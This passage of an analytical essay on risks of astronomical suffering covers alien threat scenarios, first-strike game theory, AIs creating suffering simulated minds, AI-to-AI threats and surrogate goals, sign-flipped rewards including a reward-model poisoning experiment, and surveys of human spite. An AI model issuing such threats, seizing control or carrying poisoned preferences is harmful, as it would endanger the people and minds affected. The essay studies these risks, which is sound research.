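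In the beneficial scenarios, humans might merely learn that aliens exist, or receive advice on avoiding a catastrophe. They might even gain from a failed attack by studying the captured technology. The neutral scenarios include aliens who hide, live too far away or broadcast nothing of interest. A stranded alien crew might also need so much help that people came to see it as a nuisance.

The harmful scenarios are the most numerous, though Baum and colleagues warn that this doesn't make harm likely. Some require no hostility. Visitors could bring a disease or an invasive species, or crush us during some unrelated manoeuvre. A civilisation could lose control of self-replicating probes or its own AI, or send a message carrying a computer virus. Even a friendly civilisation might demoralise humanity by being so much more advanced.

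Aliens might also harm us deliberately. Selfish aliens might eat people, enslave them or get rid of a future rival. Aliens with an impartial ethics might destroy humanity because they could support more lives with the same resources, or because they thought our expansion threatened other civilisations. Turchin imagines morally advanced visitors so appalled by how we manage the planet that they cut its population to 500 million.

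In the scenario closest to cruelty, aliens keep people for entertainment. The astronomers Shklovskii and Sagan compared this to keeping sea lions because they can balance a ball on their noses. The keepers enjoy the trick and have no wish for the animal to suffer. None of the scenarios on the list requires aliens who want suffering for its own sake. This is weak evidence about aliens, since human writers thought of every scenario, but the list does show that forecasters who start by imagining a conqueror overlook many other routes to disaster.

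### The argument that survivors must be peaceful

Some astronomers draw a hopeful conclusion from the same human record. Carl Sagan wrote in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994, quoted in Stafforini) that science gives every civilisation the power to destroy itself. He wrote that some limit what they may do and pass safely through "the time of perils", while others perish. Jill Tarter, a former director of the Center for SETI Research, told an interviewer that she couldn't make sense of a civilisation surviving far longer than ours and still being aggressive.

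Part of this argument is sound, because any old civilisation we meet has almost certainly found a way to avoid destroying itself. Suppose that half of all young civilisations are reckless and run a 1 percent risk of destroying themselves each century, while the other half are careful and run a 0.01 percent risk. After 100,000 years, about 90 percent of the careful ones survive but only about 4 in 100,000 of the reckless ones, so careful survivors outnumber reckless ones by about 21,000 to one.

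A civilisation that has survived need not have become kind to strangers. In *SETI and Altruism* (Gilster, 2020), a dialogue between Gilster and the science writer Keith Cooper, Cooper objects that survival alone doesn't show that a civilisation is peaceful. A world government might have kept the peace by force, or one nation might have exterminated all the others. Human history also gives a reason for doubt. Turchin accepts that a person's chance of dying by violence has fallen at least tenfold over a few thousand years, but he credits this to people cooperating in ever larger groups, which suppressed violence among members. Wars between societies grew in size over the same period.

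Tarter's evidence also comes from humans. She cites ethnographies of 31 hunter-gatherer societies as a sign that people used to be more violent. HuffPost's *Cultural Evolution, Extraterrestrials, and Active SETI* argues that anthropologists studied such societies only after they had met industrial and usually imperial powers, whose pressure may have caused some of the fighting. Evolution has no built-in direction, so aliens will be aggressive if aggression works where they live. Tarter expects long-lived societies to limit their populations, but a civilisation that has learned to leave its planet no longer has to.

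The hope behind the argument is easier to see in its older versions. Turchin grew up in the Soviet Union on science fiction in which any species capable of interstellar travel had also achieved communism. He describes an equally optimistic Western version in which advanced aliens are democrats with free markets. In Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014), David Brin says that Sagan took a warning that humanity must grow up or annihilate itself and generalised it to every other species. In each version, people imagined aliens with the future they wanted for their own society, just as Epley's volunteers attributed their own opinions to God.

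In a more careful variant, Baum and colleagues argue that if rapid growth across a galaxy always ends in collapse, the civilisations that last will be those that use resources sustainably and have less need of ours. As evidence, they cite sustainable human populations, which tend to protect their ecosystems. They also describe an exception, a civilisation that expands as fast as it sustainably can and consumes whatever it reaches.

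### Evolution on other planets

An inference from humans to aliens would be stronger if it rested on a cause that affects both. Natural selection is the obvious candidate, since any living alien presumably descends from ancestors that competed to survive. The HuffPost contributor cites the anthropologist Douglas Raybeck's suggestion that hunting poses hard problems and so favours intelligence. If so, intelligent species may often descend from predators.

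Turchin adds that in war, most people are reluctant to kill other humans but find it easier when the enemy's culture is very different, because they can persuade themselves that the enemy isn't really human and that war is a kind of pest control. Aliens who evolved under similar pressures wouldn't have to persuade themselves, since we are not members of their species.

This is a reasonable argument for expecting aggression, or at least a lack of restraint. It gives little reason to expect cruelty, because someone who poisons rats usually wants them gone and has no interest in their pain. Some social aliens might still have evolved sadism or spite from punishing cheats or competing with rivals, but these origins are conjectures even for humans. Kind (2025), in *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion*, lists torture by sadistic aliens as a possibility but considers it too "anthropocentric"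 for an encounter between genuinely foreign life forms. The argument from shared evolution suggests that some aliens may be more like humans than that.

### Fear between strangers

Fear could lead two civilisations to attack each other even if their evolution had nothing in common. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) draw on the philosophy of language to argue that neither side could convince the other by radio that it was harmless. People learn an unknown language by watching how its speakers use words in particular situations, which they can't do through radio signals exchanged across light years. Each side might therefore strike first because it feared that the other would, a situation called a Hobbesian trap.

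A fast spacecraft could itself be a weapon. Korhonen calculates that a 1,000-kilogram craft travelling at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tons of TNT, about half the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. A civilisation confined to one planet might therefore see any starship as a mortal threat. A US military study group reasoned similarly in 1954, when it briefed President Eisenhower on a proposal to provoke war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a real menace.

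The United States didn't adopt the plan, and Korhonen thinks aliens would have similar reasons not to attack. An attacker can't be sure of killing everyone, and survivors or witnesses might retaliate. Even a radio message from an apparently weak planet could be a trap for aggressors. He admits that he is also inferring this from humans, and that aliens may not share our idea of unacceptable losses. *SETI From the Perspective of Intercivilizational Politics* (2022) argues more generally that nobody can work out what would be rational for aliens without knowing how much risk they would accept.

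The number of civilisations also matters. In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many more exist unseen, and that something has kept them from attacking. If both sides drew this conclusion, they could avoid the trap.

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examines how far unseen parties weaken the case for striking first. He reviewed sixteen treatments of the problem, which is best known from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), and found that ten assumed a fixed set of players. In his own example, a civilisation has found a neighbour that is certain to attack. It has a 90 percent chance of getting through any round in which nobody attacks it. The neighbour's attacks begin in the second round and succeed 99 percent of the time, while its own first strike succeeds 90 percent of the time. Over three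 rounds, the average number at whose start it still exists is

- after striking: 1 + 0.9 + 0.73 = 2.63
- after doing nothing: 1 + 0.9 + 0.01 = 1.91.

Striking looks clearly better, but an unseen third party might punish a civilisation that strikes or protect one that doesn't. Dam proves that striking is sure to remain the better choice for a civilisation, whatever else it believes, only if it puts the probability that any unseen party acts at 44.5 percent or less. This limit falls to 3.9 percent if 200 rounds follow the first instead of two. The result isn't an argument for restraint, since an unseen party could also make striking the better choice, but it shows that a forecast of war based on two frightened players depends on the assumption that no one else is involved.

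Of the motives that humans and aliens might share, fear depends least on human psychology, because it requires only that both sides want to survive and can't trust each other. Fear could lead aliens to attack suddenly under some conditions. It gives no reason to expect cruelty, since a frightened attacker wants to end the threat quickly and gains nothing from a victim's pain.

### The civilisations that travel

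Humans are more likely to meet some kinds of civilisation than others. Centauri Dreams (2026) describes the argument, which the physicist Frank Tipler developed, that a single civilisation could reach every star in the galaxy with self-copying probes. Suppose one civilisation in 1,000 settles a million planetary systems and the other 999 each stay in one. A traveller who picked an inhabited system at random would find the expanding civilisation 99.9 percent of the time. So even if nearly all civilisations were content to stay at home, the ones we met might be expansionist.

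This argument does not depend on an analogy with Columbus, and it is the best reason to expect that visitors will want resources. William Lane reaches a similar conclusion in *Self-Preservation and Information* by applying instrumental convergence to alien civilisations. But Korhonen points out that nobody has seen any sign of a civilisation stripping one star system after another, which makes it doubtful that one exists in our galaxy.

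Expansion can also have gentle motives. A civilisation could send probes to every star out of curiosity or a wish to spread its religion, just as it could out of greed, and selection for expansion would favour all three motives. Selection would favour cruelty only if cruelty helped a civilisation to spread, and tormenting the inhabitants of each new system would more likely slow it down.

The travellers may be machines. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be an artificial general intelligence, and that it would threaten our existence. If so, its makers' evolution would be a poor guide to its motives, except any it inherited from them, and human history would be an even worse guide.

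## How great suffering could arise without a wish to cause it

Even if no alien or machine were cruel, suffering could still reach an astronomical scale. Slave traders shipped close to 12 million Africans across the Atlantic because it was profitable, and farmers crowd animals into sheds because it makes meat cheap. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, use both as examples of technology creating suffering as well as preventing it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points to natural selection, which has no motives but has produced enormous misery among wild animals.

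### Simulated minds and suffering workers

In Baumann's example of an incidental s-risk, an AI runs simulations to learn about human psychology. It might simulate a city, put the inhabitants through a famine or a coup, record what they did, delete them and start again. If the simulation copied human brains in enough detail, the inhabitants might be conscious, in which case their hunger and fear would be real. Bostrom called this "mind crime" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

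Sotala and Gloor describe other reasons an AI might create minds that suffer. Before expanding into space, it might estimate how many rival civilisations to expect by repeatedly simulating the evolution of life, including the suffering of wild animals. It would also need workers, either robots or programs. Pain guides behaviour in animals, and the fact that it evolved suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. They cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions push an animal towards one specific response, such as flight, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. An AI that wanted workers to respond to trouble in fixed ways, and had no use for their friendships, might give them something like fear but not joy.

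People who benefit from suffering often still try to reduce it. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), Sotala points out that opponents of factory farming work hard to reform it. If an AI without empathy ran everything, nobody could do the same for its workers.

The main doubt is whether such minds would exist. Nobody knows whether a computer program can suffer. If very simple programs can, an indifferent AI might create huge numbers of suffering minds by accident, but if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, the AI might create few or none. A superintelligence might also predict people well enough from a crude model, as astronomers predict a planet's orbit without simulating its atoms. As the Center on Long-Term Risk concedes, the same processes could also create happy minds. These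 could improve the overall balance but would not remove the suffering.

Even an AI that cares about suffering might create it. Sotala and Gloor consider one that aims to maximize happiness minus suffering. Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. If designing painless workers took one extra day, an AI that accepted this figure would count that day as a loss of 86,400 × 10¹⁴, or nearly 10¹⁹, lives. It would start immediately with workers that suffer, unless it expected their suffering to outweigh that loss.

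### Easily met goals

How many simulations an AI runs depends partly on what else it could do with the resources. For example, a paperclip maximiser won't run a simulation that uses enough material for a million paperclips if the knowledge gained would let it make only 900,000 extra.

Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, compares this machine with a "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep a single paperclip safe. A protector that controlled a galaxy would have almost no other use for it, so it would run the same simulation even if that made the paperclip only slightly safer, much as Bostrom's machine keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. Gloor expects an AI that cares only about its own reward signal to behave similarly, since it too would have vast resources left over after securing that signal.

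An easily met goal may give an AI less reason to seize power, but on this argument it makes the AI more dangerous if it does seize power. The argument fails for a system that stops once its paperclip is safe enough. Gloor also mentions that a protector may be easier to bargain with, so it might trade the use of its spare resources to a maximiser for something it wanted, leaving fewer for simulations.

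### Threats

An AI could also create suffering because another agent wants to prevent it. According to Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk is concerned about conflict between AI systems mainly because of such deliberately created suffering. In Baumann's terms this would be an agential s-risk, though it requires no sadism.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) explains the mechanism with a commercial example. Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless it leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100, Bob loses customers, and neither gains anything. In the case that worries s-risk researchers, an indifferent AI threatens to simulate billions of minds in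 torment unless a compassionate AI gives up territory.

Threats can be worth making even if they usually fail. Suppose Bob's departure is worth $1,000 to Alice, and carrying out a threat when he refuses to leave costs her $100. She gains on average if more than 1 in 11 threats succeed. If one in ten succeeded, she would still come out ahead, but she would carry out nine threats for every one that worked. If creating suffering cost her less, threats would be worth making at even lower rates of success.

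This assumes that Alice will carry out her threat after it has failed, even though doing so would then only lose her money. An AI might make such a threat convincing by handing the decision to a program that others could inspect. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns that such commitments could also start conflicts by accident. Two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource before either could check what the other had done. A promise to back down if the demands clashed might not help, because a rival that knew of the promise could exploit it by demanding more.

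Threats of this kind also require at least two powerful agents, one of which cares about something the other can harm, so an AI that controlled everything would have nobody to threaten. An agent known never to give in would be a poor target, though it might have trouble convincing others that it would hold out. And a threat to torment simulated minds works only if the target believes those minds can suffer, which nobody yet knows how to prove.

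Oesterheld and colleagues tested a remedy called a surrogate goal. For example, Bob might tell his agent to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as Alice spending $100 on hostile advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn her own money with the same chance of success, and if she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. To test whether language models could follow this policy, the researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. Training a model on examples worked much better than simply instructing it to treat the two threats alike. A method with three prompts worked about as well as training and had the fewest side effects. The model first detected a money-burning threat, then translated it into an ordinary one, and then answered the translation without seeing the original.

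These results show that a language model can follow the policy in short written scenarios, but not that a rival would believe it. Alice has no reason to burn money unless she trusts that Bob's agent cares whether she does. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects capable AIs to adopt remedies like this by default, but thinks that the AIs or their developers could rule these remedies out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal.

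### The sign error

Another danger, besides indifferent machines, is a near miss, in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI human values but the remaining error produces great suffering. Brian Tomasik, who writes about s-risks on his website Reducing Suffering, illustrates this with two deliberately simple examples.

In the scenario Buhler calls SignFlip, developers write down everything humanity values as a function *V*, which scores every possible future, and tell the AI to maximise it. One wrong sign makes the AI maximise −*V* instead, so it looks for the future people would most hate and fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. This AI would be a sadist by Buhler's definition, but because of a sign error, so someone who looked for cruelty in its training text or its history of competition would not find the cause. The same error in a paperclip maximiser would do little extra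 harm, because the AI would minimise paperclips and there are few to remove.

Tomasik compares this to a typing error in the 2016 American presidential campaign. An aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, asked the campaign's technical staff about an email that appeared to come from Google. Charles Delavan, one of the staff, replied that it was "legitimate" when he meant "illegitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. A correct reply or gibberish would have done no harm.

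OpenAI once made a sign error of this kind while training a language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a code change reversed the reward, so the model learned to produce whatever human raters would score lowest. Reversing the reward would usually have led to incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed a second term, which kept the model writing natural language. Because the raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

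More recent work shows how easily training can reverse a learned preference. Developers often train models using a reward model, a network that scores answers. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took a reward model already trained on 26 million pairs of answers and trained it further on 1,000 pairs labelled so that harmful advice counted as better. All 1,000 came from a single field, either medicine or finance. In seven other fields, where the model had never preferred the harmful answer, it now did so 86 percent of the time after the medical training and 97 percent after the financial training. It lost only about 5 points on a standard test of reward models, so a developer who checked only the overall score might miss the change. A control version trained to prefer polite answers chose the harmful one less than 10 percent of the time.

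The reversal was incomplete on broader questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, where the retrained versions preferred the harmful answer only 17 and 37 percent of the time. Puri and Prakash had also reversed every label on purpose. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that accidental reversals are common in human feedback and proposes a training method that allows for them. But if reversals are scattered and make up fewer than half of the labels, the majority still favors the right answer. A single error in the code is more dangerous because it can reverse every label.

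### How likely a sign error would have to be

Tomasik uses a rough calculation to show why even a tiny chance of a sign error might matter. Call the greatest possible amount of suffering 1, and suppose that the future will by default contain a millionth of it. An AI that successfully opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth, while a sign-flipped one adds almost 1. If the chance of a flip is *p*, the expected change in suffering is

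*p* × (1 − 10⁻⁶) − (1 − *p*) × 10⁻⁶ = *p* − 10⁻⁶.

Giving the AI a concern for suffering therefore increases expected suffering if *p* is above one in a million. The calculation leaves out happiness, which many people would also count.

The best-known estimate of *p* comes from *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of OpenAI's bug. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, said he would probably have started at about 1 in 3,000, but an objection had lowered his estimate tenfold, to about 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten. The objection was that developers would notice the misbehaviour and switch the system off while it was still too weak to resist, as OpenAI did. Another participant put the chance below one in a million for an AI that starts out knowing nothing, because a reversed objective usually stops such a system from learning at all.

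That participant was more worried about a system that already knew a great deal before developers inserted a goal for it to take literally, but doubted that anyone would build one. Today's language models fall in between. They learn about the world before developers train their preferences, but this training changes them gradually, so developers have time to notice an error. Another objection in the discussion was that everything except the sign would have to be nearly perfect. If the AI's description of human values were wrong in other ways, reversing it might just produce a machine that used people for fuel.

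Kokotajlo's central estimate is about 33 times Tomasik's threshold, and his lowest is more than three times the threshold. But the threshold depends on a guess about how much suffering the default future would hold. If that future held a ten-thousandth of all possible suffering, the threshold would be 1 in 10,000 and the central estimate would fall below it. Because the inputs are so uncertain, the calculation is a good reason to guard against sign errors but gives little reason to keep concern for suffering out of AI. Tomasik reaches no overall verdict. He suspects that such concern does good among people who research these questions, but he is less sure about writing it into an AI.

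### Misbuilt minds

In Tomasik's other example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the brains it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. He expects much less suffering per unit of resources than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't aiming at suffering. But it would keep building these creatures wherever it could, because it would count each one as a success.

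Sotala and Gloor describe a related error, in which an AI learns human values from the historical record and gives too much weight to values that people later abandoned. Some doctors in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. An AI that adopted this priority could withhold pain relief from everyone without any wish to hurt them.

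Teaching an AI to care about animals could increase suffering if the AI makes mistakes in building minds. A human brain has about 85 billion neurons and a cow's about 3 billion, so Tomasik estimates that the computing power needed to simulate one human could simulate about 28 cows. Suppose animal advocates persuade the AI's designers that a cow counts for a tenth as much as a human. The AI would then simulate cows rather than humans, because 28 cows would count for as much as 2.8 humans. If it mistakenly made the cows miserable, there would be 2.8 times as much suffering, by the advocates' standard, as in a universe of equally miserable humans.

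### Alignment work and near-miss risk

These examples suggest that alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the goals people intend, could increase one kind of suffering risk. Tomasik compares the relationship to the Laffer curve, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0 or 100 percent and the most somewhere in between. An AI built with no alignment research would have goals unrelated to people, so it couldn't narrowly miss human values, and one built with perfect research wouldn't miss them at all. The risk of a near miss is highest somewhere between the two.

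A simple model shows how an AI could cause great suffering without wanting to. Suppose the AI's goal has ten parts, and developers get each part right with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance of getting each part right | All ten right | Exactly one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 70% | 3% | 12% |
| 90% | 35% | 39% |
| 99% | 90% | 9% |

Improving from 50 to 90 percent raises the chance of complete success from almost nothing to about a third, but it also makes exactly one error about 40 times as likely. Improving from 90 to 99 percent makes exactly one error much less likely. Many single errors would be harmless, so the last column overstates the danger.

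The curve covers only near misses, and other suffering risks may fall as AI goals get closer to human ones. Sotala and Gloor expect general alignment research to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering because most people don't want such suffering to happen. An AI that didn't want it either would have a reason not to create painful simulations or suffering workers, and to stop other agents from creating them.

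Tomasik also doubts that near misses are worse overall than either failure or success. An AI that built unhappy minds by mistake might still understand human values well enough to prevent the worst agonies, such as torture or being eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maximiser would allow them in any simulation it found useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand what makes a mind conscious and so create far fewer conscious minds than a successful one. He hesitates mainly because of the sign error, which could be so terrible that it outweighs everything else in the comparison even if it is very unlikely.

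Complete success wouldn't remove the danger either. An AI might faithfully serve people who cared only about humans, and so ignore the suffering of its own programs. Gloor also imagines developers telling an AI to give everyone alive a planet or galaxy to rule as they please. Some of those rulers would be cruel. An AI that cares about suffering is also easier to blackmail, because rivals could create suffering to control it. Sotala and Gloor therefore warn against making reducing suffering an AI's backup goal in case its main goal fails.

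Doing less alignment research probably wouldn't bring back the safe left-hand end of Tomasik's curve. Companies already train models on human writing and human ratings because this makes them useful, so their systems would contain human concepts even if nobody worked on safety. Tomasik thinks research aimed specifically at near misses would probably achieve more than changing the total amount of alignment research.

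Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* proposes one such precaution, keeping a complete description of human values out of early AI systems. Developers could give the same label to death and to every fate worse than death. An AI whose goals were reversed by a sign error would then have no description of torment to pursue, and a blackmailer couldn't use the AI's goals to identify the worst possible threat. Arbital also considers adding a decoy to the AI's goals by ranking a harmless event as the worst possible outcome, such as a certain number appearing on a piece of paper. An AI with reversed goals would then fill the universe with pieces of paper bearing that number. But an AI able to revise its own goals would probably delete the decoy, since the event is likely to happen only if those goals list it as terrible.

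A reader of the Arbital page points out that an AI that gives death and worse fates the same label would have no preference between everyone's death and everyone's endless torment. To prevent harmful side effects, Arbital proposes that the AI avoid every effect on the world that its operators haven't approved. This would prevent simulated suffering only if the AI counts what happens inside its own computers as an effect on the world.

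## How the assumed motive changes an estimate of suffering risk

An indifferent AI and a sadistic one could both cause suffering on an astronomical scale, but they differ in how likely they are and how much suffering they would cause. A forecaster can compare them by multiplying the probability of each motive by the suffering expected if an AI with that motive gains control, then add the results to estimate the total expected suffering.

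### A simple estimate

Suppose that one agent, human or machine, will eventually control most of the resources within reach of Earth. Let the probability that it is indifferent be 0.9, and call the suffering it would then cause as a by-product 1 unit. Suppose that a sadistic agent would cause 100,000 units and that any other agent would cause none. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. If *p* is the probability of sadism, the expected suffering is

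0.9 × 1 + *p* × 100,000.

| Probability of sadism | Units from indifference | Units from sadism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 9 in a million | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 100 | 100.9 |

The two motives contribute equally to the estimate when sadism has a probability of 9 in a million. Raising that probability from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 increases the total a hundredfold, yet few people have any feeling for the difference between those two probabilities.

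A sadistic agent could cause 100,000 times as much suffering as an indifferent one with the same resources. The indifferent agent would spend most of its resources on its own goal and perhaps a thousandth of them on minds that suffer. It would also build those minds to do a job. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) argues that minds designed for a task would probably produce much less suffering per unit of resources than minds designed to suffer. If they produce a hundredth as much, a sadist who used everything for torment would cause 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 times as much suffering.

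Either factor could be badly wrong. Gloor's paperclip protector, which has few other uses for its resources, might spend half of them on simulations and cause 500 units of suffering. If all indifferent agents did the same, sadism would need a probability of 4.5 in 1,000 to contribute as much to the estimate as indifference.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also give a reason to expect *p* to be small. What future agents want for others could match what we would want after careful reflection, be unrelated to it, or be its exact opposite. Because there are vastly more ways to be unrelated than opposite, they consider it fairly unlikely that a large share of future preferences will oppose ours. Like the argument from the space of possible minds, this assumes that preferences arise more or less at random. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that sadistic, hateful and vengeful preferences exist today, but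 believe that most human preferences about others are positive.

### What projection does to the sum

Suppose indifference accounts for nine tenths of the expected suffering and sadism, with a true probability of 1 in a million, accounts for the rest. A forecaster who pictures every powerful mind as a human tyrant puts the probability of sadism at 1 in 1,000. Their estimate of total expected suffering would be about 101 times the correct figure, and they would direct nearly all preventive work at sadism instead of indifference.

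Now suppose the true probability is 1 in 1,000, but a forecaster dismisses cruel minds as science fiction and enters zero. Rounding such a small chance to zero is harmless for most purposes, but here it lowers the estimate from 100.9 units to 0.9 and misses more than 99 percent of the expected suffering.

A forecaster can also estimate the probability of sadism correctly but underestimate total suffering by leaving out suffering caused by indifference, such as that of minds in research simulations. If the probability of sadism is 1 in a million, they would count only a tenth of the total. They might also declare an AI safe because it had passed every test for malice.

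Projection can therefore push the estimate either way. People tend to set *p* too low when they start from their own motives, and may set it too high when they start from those of history's conquerors. A forecaster who expects ordinary human sympathy from a machine makes another mistake by lowering the 0.9. No experiment has yet shown which of these errors is most common.

### Published probabilities

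Kokotajlo's rough figure of 1 in 30,000 for a catastrophic sign error could be used for *p*, because such an error would produce an AI that wants suffering. With that value, such an AI would contribute 3.3 units, nearly four times as much as indifference. Little evidence supports the figure. One defence of it in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* is that the error has already happened once, in an important system at a major AI company, and that greater care in future might reduce the probability only about tenfold.

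One participant put the chance below one in a million for an AI that starts out knowing nothing, and that estimate would add less than 0.1 units. The participant stopped at one in a million mainly because they were wary of smaller probabilities, so the true figure could be far lower.

The same participant objected to acting on a number chosen in this way and compared it to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to torture an unimaginable number of people unless you hand over $5. Even a tiny chance that the threat is real seems to outweigh the money. The participant would give the stranger's story a probability of about 1 in a million and still refuse to pay. If that is reasonable, it may also be reasonable to ignore the sadism term when *p* is tiny. Another participant replied that people refuse partly because paying would encourage more threats, whereas a software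 bug doesn't respond to incentives. That reply removes one reason to ignore small probabilities, but it doesn't provide better evidence for them.

Other sources are less specific. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that suffering risks are comparable to human extinction in probability and severity, but their claim covers all suffering risks, including suffering that arises as a by-product. In the online exchange *How likely are s-risks*, a reader asked whether researchers had published rough probabilities. The respondent gave none and reported no consensus, but described a common attitude that such outcomes are very unlikely compared with either extinction or success. The respondent was particularly worried about a sadistic human controlling an obedient AI.

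### Survey evidence of human malice

Estimates of sadism in aliens and machines are based on conjecture, but some humans do want others to suffer. Psychologists usually study this wish as part of the Dark Tetrad. Morten Moshagen and his colleagues use the term Dark Factor for what such traits have in common.

More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries have answered a short questionnaire about spite. Nearly 17 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to go to hell with them. About 21 percent said they would take a punch if someone they disliked would then receive two. In the earlier formula for spite, that exchange is worthwhile only if −1 + 2*s* is above zero, so *s* towards the disliked person must be greater than a half.

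Both statements mention a sacrifice, which makes them better evidence than a statement about enjoying fights. But nobody had to take a punch, and people may agree with such a statement because they are angry with one person or like a strong phrase. The respondents also chose to take part, so they may differ from the general population. But people have good reason to hide such wishes, so the true figures could be higher. Only about 3 percent of people who took the survey online had an overall score as dark as the score for agreeing with every dark statement and rejecting every kind one.

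### Eternal punishment

Many people who would never call themselves sadists think wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even when punishment neither deters nor reforms anyone. Philosophers call this view retributivism, and the wish behind it counts as sadistic under Buhler's definition.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and his co-authors, reports a survey that measured an extreme form of the desire to punish. The researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed the 1,084 who met their criteria for inclusion. The survey asked whether participants agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The researchers counted only those who agreed and who also said, in answer to two separate questions, that the worst people should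 feel unbearable pain "forever" and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved this.

Between 11 and 14 percent of participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan met all three conditions, compared with 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Religion can't fully explain the result, because most people in Britain and China are atheists or agnostics. Scores on a sadism questionnaire correlated only weakly (0.25) with wanting to create hell, accounting for about 6 percent of the variation in answers. Most of the support therefore came from something other than the kind of sadism the questionnaire measures, possibly moral conviction.

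Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, and even if each had spent 100 years in agony, the total would be 10 trillion years of suffering. Punishing one percent of humanity, about 80 million people, for a billion years would cause 8,000 times as much. A long enough punishment could therefore become a suffering risk even if it were limited to a small minority on one planet.

The survey is weak evidence that anyone would do this. The researchers excluded almost two thirds of their participants, many of the rest answered inconsistently, and the online samples did not represent their countries. Agreeing with a sentence about hell is also very different from building one. The researchers know of no serious theologian who has proposed that humans should do so, and they expect most believers to find the idea blasphemous. But some theologians have thought that the punishment would give pleasure.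 In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus quotes Jonathan Edwards, who wrote that the sight of hell's torments would make the saints happier forever.

### Malevolent rulers and fanatical movements

Cruel wishes matter most in people who gain power. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, mention that Hitler had a film made of the hanging of the men who plotted to kill him in 1944. His minister Albert Speer said that Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly. They also cite accounts of Mao enjoying the sight of torture and of Stalin giving detailed instructions for it. Narcissistic and Machiavellian people often crave power, and their traits may help them get it. DiGiovanni suggests that people who want others to suffer may be unusually good at manipulation, because dark traits occur together.

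Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. They also accept that political instability and extreme ideologies may explain atrocities better than personality does. Still, Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. This suggests that personality matters, although the three men ruled in different circumstances.

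Althaus and his co-authors later wrote about ideological fanaticism, which they define as the combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. By their count, it was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Of the other two, they attribute King Leopold's rule in the Congo mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to rivalry between states.

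This record shows that fanatics kill on an enormous scale, but it is weaker evidence that they want people to suffer, since hatred can also lead to quick killing. The researchers note that the torture in Nazi, Soviet and Khmer Rouge camps often seemed to go beyond what deterrence or interrogation required, and they infer that the torturers also wanted retribution. That is plausible, but guards may also have been careless, afraid of their superiors or competing to look loyal. The list includes only intentional mass killings, so it can't show what share of all harm was intentional.

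More time to think might not change such people's minds. Althaus argues that ideological fanatics see doubt as evil, and that some malevolent people approve of their own traits and see empathy as weakness. Both groups would therefore resist a process meant to improve everyone's values.

### What AI would add

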